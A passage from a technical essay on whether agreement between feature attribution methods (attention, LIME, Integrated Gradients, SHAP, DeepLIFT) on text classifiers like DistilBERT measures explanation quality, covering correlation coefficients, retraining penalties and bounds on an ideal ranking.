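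On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the attribution methods more (0.17) than they agree with each other (0.11). The reverse is true on the BiLSTM, so a standard that rejects attention there would favor it over the attribution methods on DistilBERT. In the published figures, attention rollout has a higher average agreement than any of the five attribution methods has with the methods unrelated to it, the highest being Integrated Gradients at 0.13. Taken literally, evaluation by agreement would rank rollout as the best explanation of DistilBERT.

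The reversal depends on how the scores are averaged. If the two related pairs are included, the attribution methods' average agreement with each other is 0.19, slightly above their 0.17 agreement with attention. Excluding the pairs seems right, since agreement between near-copies shouldn't count in a method's favor. But attention is then compared with both members of each family, while the other methods have fewer comparisons. A fairer count treats each related pair as one method, which leaves three (LIME, the Integrated Gradients family and the DeepLIFT family). These agree with each other at 0.11 and with attention at 0.17, so the reversal still holds.

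Two differences between the studies limit how far this result undermines Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper. Neely and colleagues did not test Jain and Wallace's reference methods, which may still agree with each other on DistilBERT. They also took DistilBERT's attention scores from rollout, not from raw weights. The DistilBERT results do contradict the general idea that established attribution methods form a consensus with which a new method should agree.

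An appendix gives a further reason for caution about the BiLSTM result. Neely and colleagues also trained each network with uniform attention, so that the weights carried no information. The BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset, while DistilBERT's fell by 18 points on MNLI and 10 on SNLI. If a BiLSTM classifies equally well without meaningful attention weights, there is no reason to expect the weights to track which words matter, and a low correlation may reflect that model more than attention in general. The test is not conclusive, because, as Neely and colleagues add, a network may solve the task differently when it has no useful attention.

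### No stable standard

The 2022 paper gives three reasons to abandon the practice, and the first follows from these numbers. If the existing methods don't correlate with one another, there is no reason to expect attention to correlate with them.

When researchers judge explanations by their agreement with a reference method, the choice of reference can determine which explanation method looks better. Suppose the question is whether LIME or attention rollout explains DistilBERT better on SST-2. LIME scores higher when the reference is Integrated Gradients (0.29 to 0.05), but rollout scores higher when it is DeepLIFT (0.13 to 0.06). Both references have respectable mathematical arguments behind them.

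Averaging over several references, as the defenders recommend, doesn't help much. An average over Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT counts one family twice, which biases it towards that family's rankings. Averaging unrelated methods is reliable only if their errors are independent and each method has some accuracy to begin with, and low agreement between the methods gives no reason to assume they are accurate.

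### Similar heatmaps with uncorrelated rankings

The second objection is that heatmaps can look alike even when their rank correlation is near zero. Neely and colleagues show DistilBERT's heatmaps for a sentence from SST-2 side by side, and at first glance they look similar. All or nearly all of the methods other than Integrated Gradients highlight the word "technically", yet the average Kendall's tau across the methods is 0.01.

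A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose two methods put the same $k$ tokens of an $n$-token sentence at the top and order everything else at random. The $k(n-k)$ pairs that join a top token to one of the others are all concordant. The remaining pairs cancel out on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If two methods rank 19 tokens and agree only on the top word, the expected tau is about 0.11, close to that of unrelated rankings. A reader would call the two heatmaps similar because both highlight the same word.

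But the same formula gives 0.28 for three shared words. An average of 0.01 is low even for methods that share only one word, unless the sentence is very long, so these heatmaps probably have little in common beyond "technically". Neely and colleagues themselves warn that heatmaps are most persuasive when someone has picked the examples, perhaps unintentionally, to fit a story. One sentence can't show how often similar heatmaps get low correlations.

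Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) provide better evidence in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. They compared six attribution methods on a DistilBERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example about shipyard workers, no two methods chose the same four top tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens made at least one method's top four. Yet most methods picked some token from "are standing" and some token from "are unloading", with one method choosing the auxiliary verb where another chose the main verb. Over the whole test set, agreement rose when they compared phrases instead of tokens. Part of the rise may be automatic, because they grouped an average of 24 tokens into 15 phrases, and two selections overlap more easily when there are fewer things to select. Still, token-level agreement is no higher when two methods choose different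 tokens from the same phrase than when they choose tokens from opposite ends of the sentence.

This objection applies only to Kendall's tau over complete token rankings. A researcher could accept it and still evaluate explanations by agreement, using a measure that gives more weight to the top tokens or works with phrases.

### Whether an ideal ranking exists

The third objection is that nobody has justified the belief that a single ideal ranking exists. Neely and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence pair from MNLI, "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlight different tokens for the same DistilBERT prediction, with an average tau of 0.05, and it is unclear which ranking would be ideal.

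They give two separate reasons for doubt. The first is that if two words together make a contradiction, an annotator has no principled way to say which matters more. That is true, but it concerns plausibility. A model could weight one word more than the other even if no person could guess which. The second reason concerns the model itself. A token ranking compresses a complicated computation into a single ordering, and according to the workshop version, there may be many equally faithful ways to do so.

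If that second claim is right, there is no single correct ranking for methods to agree on, and two methods could disagree without either being wrong. But the MNLI example doesn't establish this. Six methods would produce six different heatmaps if there were six legitimate rankings, but also if there were only one and most of the methods missed it.

### The reductio

The workshop paper contains a sharper argument, which the extended version drops. Anyone who embraced agreement as evaluation, Neely and colleagues wrote, would have to conclude that at most one of the chosen methods is near the ideal. The others would then be unable to explain transformers or text-pair tasks. They took this as evidence against the assumptions behind the practice. Step by step:

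1. There is one ideal ranking for each text, and a good explanation correlates strongly with it.
2. Two rankings that both correlate strongly with the ideal also correlate with each other.
3. On DistilBERT, unrelated attribution methods hardly correlate with each other.
4. So at most one of them is near the ideal.
5. That conclusion is unacceptable, so the practice has a false assumption behind it.

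The first four steps are sound apart from a detail. "At most one" should read "at most one family", because Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agree well enough that both could be moderately close to the ideal. (How close two methods can both be, given their tau, is a matter of calculation.)

A defender can reject the fifth step, which holds that the conclusion is unacceptable. Perhaps most attribution methods really are bad at explaining transformers. Jukić and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion from the same low correlations, and earlier work cited in the workshop paper makes it easier to believe. Camburu and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP tend to rank a token that contributes nothing as the most relevant one. Hooker and colleagues found gradient-based methods no better than random rankings in a test that removes the top features and retrains the model. Someone who has read those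 results will not find it absurd that four out of five methods are wrong.

Step 5 requires independent evidence that at least two unrelated methods rank DistilBERT's tokens well. Neely and colleagues offer none, so the reductio does not refute the use of agreement as evaluation. A sound test would show low agreement if it were applied to poor methods.

But this defense also undermines agreement as a measure of quality. If most attribution methods do rank DistilBERT's tokens badly, then a new method that correlates well with Integrated Gradients has most likely matched a bad ranking, and its correlation is no evidence of quality. If the methods are all fine and disagree because several rankings are legitimate, then a low correlation with Integrated Gradients is no evidence of a fault. Either way, correlation with an arbitrarily chosen reference doesn't show which method is better, which is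 what Abnar and Zuidema, for example, used it for when they chose between rollout and flow.

This dilemma restates the first objection, that there is no stable standard, without requiring anyone to reject the ideal ranking. It is the main argument against the practice. The heatmap objection is an argument for a better coefficient. The objection to a single ideal would be more fundamental if someone proved it, but in these two papers it remains a demand for justification.

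The dilemma can be avoided if one of the reference methods is close to the ideal, even if the rest are not, and researchers can identify it by other means. Agreement with that method would then be worth having, but agreement alone can't identify it. The workshop paper allows for the limiting case, in which a ground-truth ranking is available and rank correlation is a proper measure of quality. The dilemma is also much weaker where the reference methods agree, as they did on the BiLSTM's film reviews in this experiment.

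### Are the outliers wrong?

There is some evidence that disagreement between methods helps a little in identifying which one is at fault, although the argument so far has assumed that it doesn't. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) asked whether the method that differs most from the others is also the most likely to be wrong.

One study used three artificial datasets of 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with labels assigned at random. A model can't learn anything from such data that carries over to new sequences, so no position or token type should stand out as important across many texts. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, ten times each, and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. For each method, they then measured how far its choices were from an even spread over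 positions and how far, on average, its choices were from those of the other methods.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest preference for particular positions. That method was the plain gradient in five of the six, and on some data it favoured the very start of the text. The outlier also had the strongest preference for particular token types in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues found a similar pattern on real sentences about cause and effect, which the models classified almost perfectly, though the pattern was less clear for texts without a causal relation.

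Part of this pattern is to be expected. When most methods spread their choices fairly evenly, a method that is far from an even spread will also be far from the other methods. The two distances would diverge only if most methods shared a bias, because an unbiased method would then be the outlier. The informative finding is therefore that the methods mostly did not share a bias on these data. The pattern also holds only for outlying methods. The methods that most resembled the others were not reliably the least biased, and Kamp and colleagues suggest only "carefully" that an anomalous method might be less reliable.

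A method that ranks features differently from a group of otherwise similar methods deserves suspicion, but agreement with the group is only weak evidence that a method is good. This fits the way Jain and Wallace used agreement better than the way later papers did. On DistilBERT, the average tau between unrelated methods is only 0.11, so the methods hardly form a group to compare against.

### Agreement as a test of interchangeability

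Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop using agreement as evaluation and to rely on diagnostic tests and human judgement instead. But they keep one use for it in the workshop paper, where they write that low agreement doesn't show that the methods are wrong, "merely that we cannot assume they are interchangeable".

LIME is so slow that Jukić and colleagues left it out of their experiments on whole test sets, and a content-moderation team might replace it with Integrated Gradients for the same reason. On DistilBERT, the average tau between the two methods was no higher than 0.29 on any dataset, so the moderators would see substantially different rankings after the switch. Tau is the right measure for detecting this change, and using it this way doesn't require an ideal ranking.

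Agreement can also show that two methods described as Shapley values do different things. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention flow, the maximum-flow method, yields Shapley values. Neely and colleagues were therefore struck that it had a tau of only 0.02 to 0.23 with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT. But the proof covers only tokens in the same layer and only one payoff, the total flow through the attention graph. Blocking a token lowers that total by exactly the flow that passes through the token, whichever other tokens are present, so that flow is its Shapley value. SHAP instead divides up the model's output. There is no reason to expect the two divisions to match, since a token can carry a lot of attention flow without affecting the predicted label.

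Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind, such as what counts as an absent feature. That explanation fits the disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP much less well. Both are designed to estimate Shapley values of the model's output, and Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. If both approximate the same quantity, a tau between 0.04 and 0.18 means that at least one of them does it badly on DistilBERT, so low agreement does expose a fault in this case.

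## Repairing the practice with other coefficients and retrained models

Agreement may still be a valid measure of explanation quality despite the low correlations on transformers. Researchers may have used the wrong coefficient, or networks that are unusually hard to explain. Jukić and colleagues test both possibilities by replacing Kendall's tau with Pearson's coefficient and retraining the networks with a penalty that is supposed to make attribution methods work better.

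### How unimportant tokens dominate tau

Jain and Wallace conceded that the order of unimportant words can pull tau down. The effect can be large because most pairs may contain only unimportant words. If three words matter in a 19-token sentence, 120 of the 171 pairs contain none of them. In a 179-token review with ten important words, 89% of the pairs contain none. Jain and Wallace responded by comparing the reference methods with each other, but this doesn't make any single tau easier to interpret.

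Jukić and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example, in which two methods explain why a classifier calls a sentence positive.

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods give almost all the attribution to "great". The seven tokens make 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant and the other 15 are discordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −0.43. Pearson's coefficient is 0.99, which matches how similar the two explanations look.

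But that 0.99 comes from one word, "great". Without it, each of B's scores is exactly 0.07 minus A's score, so Pearson's coefficient for the other six words is −1. The large score that both methods give "great" raises the coefficient to 0.99, and would keep it high for almost any arrangement of the six small scores. This is a problem only if other words matter too. For example, suppose both methods give "great" 1.00, A gives 0.50 to "old", B gives 0.50 to "movie", and all other scores are zero. Pearson's coefficient is still 0.73, though the methods disagree about which word is second most important.

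The example also produces an unusually low tau, because B ranks the six small scores in the reverse of A's order. If B ranked those six at random, the expected tau would be 0.29.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) uses two invented pairs of explanations to show that Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can conflict. In one pair, Pearson's coefficient is 1 although the rankings differ a lot. In the other, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is −0.83. This can happen because the paper ranks features by absolute score, so a feature can have the same rank in two explanations that give it opposite signs.

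On real models, Jukić and colleagues found higher values with Pearson's coefficient in almost every comparison. These are some of their averages for DistilBERT:

| Pair | SST, tau | SST, Pearson | IMDb, tau | IMDb, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
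| DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

They take the higher values as a sign that tau had penalised trivial differences between tokens of similar importance. Part of the increase has a duller explanation, which is that the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores they are related by

$$r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$$

so a tau of 0.19 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of 0.29 with no special noise among the unimportant tokens. The observed value was 0.34. Attribution scores aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough conversion, but it accounts for about half to two-thirds of the increase in each row of the table. And unrelated methods still correlate weakly. With Pearson's coefficient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients reach 0.20 on SST, which nobody would call agreement.

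Pearson's coefficient also uses the sizes of the scores, but in interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 24 of 25 data scientists said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME's are coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are shares of the output. Rescaling one method's scores leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged, so the methods don't need a common unit. However, the coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it can be below 1 even when both methods rank every feature the same.

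### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues held half-hour interviews with those 25 data scientists, who worked for American technology and finance companies and regularly explained models to customers and managers. Nearly all of them (22) said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21, or 84%, had often seen the methods disagree. They described four kinds of disagreement:

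- The methods pick different top features (21 participants, who typically looked at the top five to ten).
- The methods give a top feature opposite signs (19). One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.
- The top features come in a different order (18).
- Two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places (16).

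Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement*, or top-$k$ overlap, is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings, and *sign agreement* counts it only if it has the same sign in both explanations. *Signed rank agreement* requires both. Two further measures, Spearman's coefficient and *pairwise rank agreement*, compare the order of any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. If there are no ties, it equals Kendall's tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

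For "The plot drags badly", deletion and Integrated Gradients have the same top two words in opposite orders. With $k = 2$, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. For the sentence about *Rashomon*, feature agreement is 1 with $k = 1$ but only 1/3 with $k = 3$, because the second and third places go to words that hardly matter. A top-$k$ measure removes the noise from unimportant tokens only if $k$ is close to the number of important ones.

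Krishna and colleagues tested six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values with a linear fit much like LIME's), the plain gradient, input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. They applied these methods to a table of data on criminal defendants, another on loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to an LSTM and an image network.

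Disagreement persisted under all six measures. On the news sentences, with $k = 11$, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, since two lists that are identical except for a shift of one place would score zero. But feature agreement, which ignores position, was also low for many pairs. It reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and input-times-gradient, compared with about 0.25 for random selections. Agreement looked better on the defendants' data, but that table has only seven features, so any two selections of five must share at least three. Feature agreement there cannot fall below 0.6, and random selections would average 0.71.

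On the photographs, agreement between methods varied greatly with the unit of explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of each image, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs use different methods, so the size of the units can't be the whole reason for the gap, but the result fits the finding that methods agree more about phrases than about tokens.

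In the tabular results, the plain gradient consistently disagreed with input-times-gradient, even for logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly. The choice of agreement coefficient did not cause this disagreement. For logistic regression, the plain gradient ranks features by weight, while input-times-gradient ranks them by weight times value, so a feature with a large weight and a value of zero can come first in one ranking and last in the other. Both rankings are correct, but they describe different quantities. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose that, before drawing a conclusion from a disagreement, researchers check that the two methods explain the same output, use features of the same size, and handle missing features in the same way.

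Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendants' data and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was shown and input-times-gradient 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%) and that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), which amounts to choosing for plausibility. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, half used a personal rule of thumb, about a third had no way of resolving them, and two would compute a measure of faithfulness.

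### Choosing k for each text

A fixed $k$ is too high for some texts and too low for others. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) instead set $k$ for each sentence from a method's scores. They select the peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and the sentence average. This rule picks one token from a run of high scores, so a phrase such as "a man in a suit" doesn't take up several places in the selection.

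They tested the rule on a DistilBERT trained on SNLI sentence pairs, with annotators' highlights for comparison. To measure agreement, they computed the share of methods that selected each token and averaged this over the tokens selected by at least one method. For two methods, the result is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{tokens both selected}}{\text{tokens either selected}}\right)$$

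so the scale runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections.

Peak selection raised agreement only slightly over $k = 4$, the average number of words that annotators highlighted. The gain was 0.02 for input-times-gradient and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. Peak selection did not improve on any fixed $k$ above 5. Part of the gain over $k = 4$ may come from selecting more tokens, because the rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradients, and larger selections overlap more by chance.

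Kamp and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by shuffling each method's scores within a sentence and comparing the result with the original. Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores and only 0.58 to 0.59 with the other five methods, which they took as evidence that the method is unreliable. But when they raised the threshold from the average of all scores to the average of the positive ones, $k$ fell to between 3 and 5, and every method agreed better with the others than with its own shuffled scores. The poor result for Integrated Gradients therefore depended at least partly on the threshold.

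With the original threshold, the average agreement over all pairs of methods was 0.61. By the formula above, two methods shared about 22% of the tokens that either selected. Choosing $k$ more carefully makes the comparison fairer, but most of the disagreement remains.

Another approach is to divide what is being explained into smaller parts. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) split news articles into groups of related sentences, had a language model summarise each group, and explained each summary separately. Four methods disagreed significantly less than on whole articles. However, a shorter text has fewer sentences to choose from, which raises overlap by chance. Explaining several partial summaries also does not explain the summary of the whole article. *GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree.

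### Penalties that keep hidden states apart

The other repair changes the model. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights explain BiLSTMs poorly because every hidden state mixes information from the whole text. In the extreme case, all the hidden states are the same vector $h$. Their weighted sum is then $h$ whatever the attention weights are, so the weights carry no information about the prediction.

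Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how close trained LSTMs come to this. They computed the mean of a text's hidden states, then the cosine of the angle between each hidden state and that mean. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. The average over the $T$ tokens is the *conicity*:

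$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

High conicity means the hidden states lie in a narrow cone. Ordinary LSTMs had values from 0.43 to 0.77, well above those of randomly directed vectors. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss, so that training favored both accurate classification and hidden states that point in different directions. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy from 81.8% to 80.0%.

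Attention in the retrained networks agreed better with gradients. Pearson's coefficient rose by an average of 64.84% in relative terms, but two datasets with very low starting values inflate this figure. The coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora question pairs and from 0.16 to 0.70 on a set of artificial reading-comprehension questions. The second rise was the largest, but the network answered only 40% of those questions correctly, with or without the penalty. The median relative rise over all 14 datasets was about 31%, and the mean coefficient still improved greatly, from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI, however, the coefficient fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

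Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, proposed a more direct penalty, called *tying*. It is the average squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of the token at the same position:

$$\text{tying}(H, E) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

A hidden state can still carry information about the context, but only if the benefit to classification outweighs the penalty for moving away from the token's own embedding. Different words have different embeddings, so tying hidden states to embeddings also keeps the hidden states of different words apart.

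Tying should raise agreement. If the penalty were strong enough to make every hidden state equal its embedding, and the attention weights were held fixed, the output before the final squashing would be a sum with one term per token, $\sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta \cdot e_t$. Input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (the last two with a baseline of zero) would all score each token by its own term, so they would agree perfectly. Tying is much weaker than this in practice, but it pushes the network towards Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, where agreement was already high.

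Jukić and colleagues applied both penalties to a BiLSTM and DistilBERT and measured agreement among DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. The table shows the mean tau over all six pairs of methods. SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences about films, and TREC contains questions sorted by the type of answer they require.

| Model and data | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
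|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

On SST, tying raised the share of token pairs in the same order from 57.5% to 66.5% for DistilBERT. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.82. The conicity penalty, which Mohankumar and colleagues had designed for LSTMs, brought no improvement for DistilBERT on two of the four datasets.

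These averages somewhat overstate agreement between the methods, because they include the two pairs that share computation. In the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings, so one of the six values in each BiLSTM average without a penalty is exactly 1. Including these pairs can't explain the rise for DistilBERT under tying, since every column uses the same six pairs.

### Low agreement on easy texts

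Jukić and colleagues found that methods agreed less about texts that were easy for the model than about ambiguous ones, although they had expected the most agreement on easy texts. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly after each of five passes through the training data, ambiguous if it did so after two or three, and hard if it never did. On SST without a penalty, the average Pearson coefficient between methods was 0.24 for easy texts, 0.36 for ambiguous ones and 0.30 for hard ones. Easy texts had a lower average than ambiguous ones on all four datasets. With tying, the SST figures rose to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.55.

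They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the prediction. A review that calls a film "dull", "lifeless" and "a waste" would remain negative without any one of those words. Gradients are small around such a text, so gradient-based methods have little to measure. In an ambiguous text, a slight change to one word can change the prediction. The measurements fit this account, since gradients were smaller where the model was more confident, and this relationship disappeared under tying.

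The finding complicates any comparison between models. Most of a test set is probably easy for an accurate classifier, so agreement may be low because the classifier is good at its task. Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT was more accurate than their BiLSTM on every dataset, but nobody has tested whether its higher accuracy explains its lower agreement.

### Training for agreement directly

Schwarzschild and colleagues put agreement itself into the training objective. Their loss combines the usual classification loss with the Spearman coefficient $s$ and Pearson coefficient $p$ between two explanations of the same prediction. With the sign arranged so that training raises the correlations, it is

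$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu s + (1-\mu)p\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the weight of Spearman relative to Pearson correlation. Training requires differentiable explanations, so the team used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation.

They trained small networks on three tabular datasets. On California Housing, where the task is to classify districts by house price, the share of feature pairs that the two methods in the training loss ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which weren't used in training. The training had evidently changed the network in a way that affected several methods, not only the two in the loss.

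The table gives test accuracy in percent, with $\mu = 0.75$ for the networks trained for agreement. The linear model is the natural comparison because anyone who can accept its accuracy can use it and needs no attribution method.

| Data | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
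| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

A drop of one or two points in accuracy is large relative to the network's lead over the linear model. On California Housing, $\lambda = 0.5$ removes about half of that lead and $\lambda = 0.75$ nearly three-quarters. With only Pearson's coefficient in the loss and $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy was 80.3%, below the linear model's.

The networks also became more nearly linear as $\lambda$ rose, but that alone does not explain the higher agreement. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement hardly changed.

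They then tested whether training for agreement had made the explanations uninformative. They added as many random features as there were real ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often an explanation ranked a random feature among its top five. On Electricity, training for agreement reduced this from 11.8% to 9.1% of predictions for LIME and from 16.0% to 9.5% for SHAP. But on California Housing, it increased the rate for SHAP from 8.7% to 20.4%. That is still far below the rate of about 98% for random rankings, but it shows that training for agreement can make explanations worse by a separate test.

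### Whether the explanations improved

A better coefficient can measure the similarity between two explanations more accurately, but it does not show whether either is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that agreement measures do not favour one method over another, and that two methods in close agreement can be "jointly wrong". *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, still treats agreement across methods as a practical indicator of robustness.

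Retraining raises a different difficulty because the new explanations describe a new model. A moderation team that wants to know why its filter removed a post last month cannot find out by training another filter with tying, even if the two are similarly accurate. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that some with identical predictions had substantially different attributions. The differences were largest between types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Retraining a DistilBERT with tying doesn't change its type, but the new model may still rely on different words than the original.

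In the penalties' defense, they also improved results on other tests of faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of trained BiLSTMs, which should damage the predictions if the weights matter. Shuffling lowered F1 on SST by 5 points without tying and by 18 with it. On IMDb, the drop grew from 13 points to 43. Mohankumar and colleagues got similar results from shuffling with their conicity penalty. They also found that erasing hidden states in order of attention weight changed the prediction sooner with the penalty.

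The shuffling result follows almost directly from the penalties, because once the hidden states differ from one another, different weights must produce a different sum. The result does show that the weights now affect the prediction, which many previously did not, but not that words with large weights are important.

Another test by Mohankumar and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. They trained a separate network to find a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately, then added up the attention on those words. On IMDb, the conicity penalty raised the selected words' share of attention from 47% to 76%, even though they made up less of the text. On Amazon reviews, their share of attention rose only from 35% to 40%, while their share of the text grew from 16% to 24%.

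So the reply is somewhat convincing for attention in LSTMs, where agreement and a fairly independent test improved together, but much less so for DistilBERT. Jukić and colleagues infer that unfaithful attention and disagreement between attribution methods have the same cause, since the same penalties reduce both. But they did not check whether DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients identified the important words more accurately after retraining, so no second test supports the rise in tau from 0.15 to 0.33. They acknowledge that judging explanations by agreement assumes that most attribution methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify.

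## What agreement implies about an unobserved correct ranking

Jukić and colleagues could not verify the assumption that most attribution methods are close to the truth, but it is possible to calculate where it must fail. Suppose that every prediction has one ideal but unobserved ranking, $T$. The tau between two methods, $A$ and $B$, limits how close both can be to $T$, whatever $T$ is. The bounds and worked figures below are new calculations, not published results, and use the tau values from Neely and colleagues' experiment.

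### What low and high agreement prove

Without ties, tau depends only on the number of discordant pairs, $d(A,B)$, and the number of all pairs, $N$:

$$\tau(A,B) = 1 - \frac{2\,d(A,B)}{N}$$

The count $d$ behaves like a distance. If $A$ and $B$ put two tokens in opposite orders, only one of them can match $T$, so the other is wrong about that pair. Every disagreement therefore adds a mistake to one method or the other, which gives the triangle inequality $d(A,B) \le d(A,T) + d(B,T)$. In terms of tau, this becomes

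$$\tau(A,T) + \tau(B,T) \le 1 + \tau(A,B)$$

For example, two rankings that both have a tau of 0.9 with $T$ must have a tau of at least 0.8 with each other, so two methods whose rankings hardly agree can't both be close to $T$.

The lowest average tau in the experiment was 0.0032, between LIME and DeepLIFT for DistilBERT on Quora question pairs. The inequality also holds for averages over texts, so the two methods' average taus with the correct ranking can add up to at most 1.0032. At least one of those taus is therefore about 0.50 or lower, which means that at least one method puts no more than about 75% of token pairs in the right order on average.

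The bound doesn't show which method is worse. If LIME were perfect, DeepLIFT would have a tau of 0.0032 with the ideal ranking, which is no better than a random order. LIME would have the same tau if DeepLIFT were perfect. Both could also have a tau of 0.50 with the ideal, if it lay halfway between their rankings. So Neely and colleagues were right that at most one of these methods can be near the ideal, if "near" means a tau above about 0.50. Two typical unrelated methods on DistilBERT have a tau of 0.11 with each other, so their average tau with the ideal can be at most 0.55.

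The argument assumes that $T$ has no ties. If many tokens have no effect on the prediction, $T$ leaves them tied, and two methods can order them differently without either being wrong. Two methods that agree only on the three important words of a 19-token sentence have an expected tau of about 0.3. Ties could therefore account for a lot of disagreement, but an average of 0.0032 is far below 0.3.

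High agreement gives a different guarantee. By the same triangle inequality, the distances from $A$ and $B$ to $T$ can differ by at most the distance between $A$ and $B$, so

$$|\tau(A,T) - \tau(B,T)| \le 1 - \tau(A,B)$$

Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of 0.97 for the BiLSTM on SST-2. Their taus with the correct ranking $T$ therefore differ by at most 0.03, so replacing one method with the other would barely change the quality of the explanation. But that quality could be high or low. The two taus would be 1 and 0.97 if $T$ were the Integrated Gradients ranking, and −1 and −0.97 if $T$ were its exact reverse. For DistilBERT on the same dataset, the two methods had a tau of only 0.50, so their taus with $T$ could differ by as much as 0.50.

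Both inequalities leave out the mistakes that the two methods share. Let $p$ be the share of all token pairs that both methods put in the wrong order. On a discordant pair exactly one method is wrong, and on a concordant pair both are right or both are wrong. Counting the mistakes gives an exact equation:

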